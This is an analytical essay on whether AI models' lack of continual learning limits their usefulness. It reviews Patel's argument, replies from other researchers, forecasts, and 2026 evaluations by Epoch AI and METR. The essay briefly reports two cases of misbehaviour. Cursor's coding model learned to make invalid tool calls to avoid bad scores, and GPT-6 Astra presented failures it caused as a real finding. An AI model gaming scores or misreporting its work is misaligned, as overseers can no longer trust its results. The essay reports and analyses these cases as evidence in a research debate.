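Patel's essays are mainly about labor. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, because a system that cannot build up context cannot hold a job. An agent that cannot hold a job could still do great harm. For a harmful project that takes a day, it needs to keep track of its work only for that day, which agents can often do with compaction and notes. In the same essay, Patel called a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" and said it made sense to prepare for one.

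The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the premise even for ordinary work. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued that models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level would still transform the economy, because people would reorganize work around what the models could do. He also pointed out that society invests heavily in human workers, such as American doctors, who need a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency. Few companies had put comparable effort into fitting a model to one job, and they had little reason to while models were improving so quickly.

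Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June essay but thought that something other than a lack of learning held models back on most useful tasks. In software, the models of the time could not match a person who had three hours to work, which Greenblatt blamed on the models' confusion and weak agent skills. He seems to have been right about software, since models have become far better at long tasks there even though their weights still stay fixed after release.

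*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper, scores models on ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5 got 57% overall and zero for long-term memory storage. Perfect memory storage would have added only ten points, so by this measure GPT-5 had other large gaps too. But an average can understate how much one gap matters, since an employee who forgot everything overnight would be much less than 90% as useful as a normal one.

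*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. His definition deliberately excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. Patel's standard is whether AI can do those jobs, so a model could meet Mollick's definition and still fail Patel's.

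### What notes can replace

Current models lack lasting learning in their weights almost by definition, since developers freeze the weights at release. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage adds little to this fact. Patel's argument depends on the stronger claim that the rest of the agent cannot make up for what the weights lack.

Mowshowitz doubted that too, because no saxophone teacher has been able to give a student hundreds of thousands of words of notes, build new tools for the student, or send the same student back in the same mental state for as many attempts as it takes. For Patel's lost writing style, he suggested saving corrected examples and giving them to the model at the start of each session. For the lost optimization, he suggested a code comment explaining why it is there.

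Both suggestions should work well for knowledge that can be put into words or examples. They are less promising for knowledge that people find hard to write down, such as a feel for what an audience will like. The change in Epoch AI's board game results between July and October 2026 suggests that, even where notes should be enough, models have only recently begun to use them well.

### A difference of degree

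Patel considered whether a model could turn a user's feedback into practice problems and train itself on them, but he thought this would be very hard and might not work for many kinds of task. In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt replied that people's learning on the job works much like reinforcement learning. They notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a coworker tells them, and they adjust.

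Greenblatt says models are worse than people at two parts of this. One is self-verification, which means judging their own work by a standard that stays reliable when they are trying to score well on it. The other is sample efficiency, which means how much they learn from each example. He thinks both are improving and calls the gaps quantitative rather than qualitative.

Experiments that update a model's weights mostly support this. Self-distillation let a model learn new skills from demonstrations with little forgetting, and SEAL learned to write better training data for itself. But Cursor's coding model also learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid bad scores, which is what Greenblatt means by poor self-verification. A gap can take many years to close even if it is only one of degree.

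Other replies are more optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems." His remark carries little weight without that evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks no special breakthrough is necessary. If developers keep scaling up their systems, he wrote, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free." Longer context windows are the obvious way to do this, but a million-token window holds less than 1% of the work records that come with a single question in LongMemEval-V2. Scaling would also have to improve the model's ability to search and condense its records. If scaling includes those improvements,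 Lambert's view fits the progress of 2026 fairly well.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, leans toward longer timelines than many AI researchers. But he thinks this limitation may hold only "until one day someone discovers a magic trick," and gives the use of reinforcement learning to train step-by-step reasoning as an example. That example is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current approach can never supply a missing function, though it doesn't show that a similar discovery is possible for learning.

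### The forecasts so far

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, predicting that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way." Others gave it more time:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | A satisfying solution in 2026 | Not met on any demanding reading |
| Patel, December 2025 | A partial version in 2026, human-level learning 5 to 10 years later | Partial progress has come, the rest is open |
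| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2025 | A 50% chance of flexible learning by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | A 50% chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person | Open |

Douglas's word "satisfying" is open to interpretation. ChatGPT now revises its notes about a user as time passes, Claude Opus 5.5 gets better at a board game with practice, and Cursor retrains its coding model on what users do. But none of these systems learns a job over six months the way Patel's editors did. With less than a month of the year left, the forecast has almost certainly failed unless better notes count as a solution. This failure is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than it seems, because developers keep weights frozen partly to keep their safety tests valid.

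Patel's December forecast has held up better. He expected a lab to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning and that would count as real progress. The advances of 2026 fit that description, whatever the companies call them. He also expected people to keep revising their ideas of what AI lacks. He wrote that by 2030 labs would have made significant progress on continual learning, and he would probably be saying that AI still needed something else. This is a concession from a skeptic, because it means that a list of missing functions drawn up today is a poor guide to which of them are necessary.

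Kokotajlo also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how learning might arrive. In it, companies add a round of training on real work every week and eventually every day, until a more elegant method replaces this in mid-2027. Cursor's updates can already come more than once a day, but they cover only coding.

### Whether AI could solve the problem itself

Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on AI speeding up AI research. He argues that once models write software better than any person, an advance that seems likely to come in 2032 could come years sooner. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

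A test from October 2026 supports Patel. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The human researchers' method, which lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes, is a small step toward the kind of learning Patel has in mind. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result was 15% of the human method's improvement.

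A November assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports the opposite view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

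The two results are compatible if models greatly speed up human researchers but cannot yet replace them. Patel's objection is to full automation, and a partial speedup would still bring his dates forward. If research on continual learning moved twice as fast, his estimate of five to ten years would shrink to two and a half to five. But METR measured overall progress, and research on continual learning may not speed up as much.

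### Why models fail at real work

If a lack of memory or learning holds current models back, it should show up in their failures at real jobs. Epoch AI looked for such failures in its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it sets for employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

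In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is still a failure, since a person would have to find and fix the remaining problems in each piece of work. A second test in November included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of its six models met the employee standard either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

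Two of the October failures had different causes. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra had set the limit itself, so a lack of memory between sessions doesn't explain the mistake. It failed to notice its own error, which is again a problem of self-verification. Better memory might have made matters worse, because the false finding would have gone into its notes.

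The other failure fits Patel's argument better. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples as a general weakness of the models. The model had the examples in front of it, so the failure was in learning rather than memory, and saving the examples for the next session would not have helped. The designer may also have had a lot of relevant experience before the task began.

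Epoch could test how much on-the-job learning would help by having a model do a series of such tasks, saving an editor's corrections after each one, and comparing its later work with a fresh copy's. If the model with the saved corrections closed the gap with employees, Patel's diagnosis would look right. If both copies kept making Astra's kind of mistake, judgment would be the more urgent problem.

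Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1, without any learning on the job, usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Patel doubts that companies can automate a whole job by training in one skill at a time, but they can evidently automate parts of one.

### Rapid gains with fixed weights

METR's broader results also show how far models can improve without learning after release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to the paper's title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

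METR rates tasks by how long they take people, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete. Before the November update, this length had recently been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

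These gains came from newer models replacing older ones. Each model's weights stay fixed, but its developer learns from its failures, collects new training data and releases a better model, sometimes within weeks. Whether the improvement happens inside one model or between several makes little difference to someone worried about what AI will be able to do in two years, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants an assistant to learn its procedures within days.

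The way models are trained, rather than a lack of memory, could explain their weakness at judgment. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction, than where software can check the answer. Better memory would probably not help much with scoring a philosophical argument, which requires no experience of a particular workplace. It might help more with designing an evaluation that METR would want, because a new employee might also need a few months to learn what is useful.

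Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that projections based on METR's tests greatly overstate what models can do in practice. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Naam attributes the difference to how messy real work is. Patel would expect such a gap, since real tasks depend on context that a model has not had a chance to learn. But vague goals and poor self-checking would also produce a gap, so the ratios don't show how much better learning would narrow it.

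### Delay, then rapid change

In June 2025, Patel expected the value of AI to jump suddenly once models could learn on the job. Copies of one model could do different jobs throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms. He does not use his argument to show that AI will stay safe.

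By December he expected a more gradual change. The first version would be incomplete, other labs would copy it, and additional experience would help less and less, since the millionth consulting agent would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He still expected AGI within a decade or two, with billions of humanlike intelligences that could copy themselves and merge what they had learned. Both essays therefore support a delay of some years and then possibly very rapid change in AI.

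Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies will soon use 10²⁷ to train a single model. If a model learned as much as a person does from the same amount of computation, one training run would equal about 3,300 lifetimes of learning and would almost immediately produce a vastly superhuman system. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it can match the best human learners, using far more data and computation to make up for inefficient learning.
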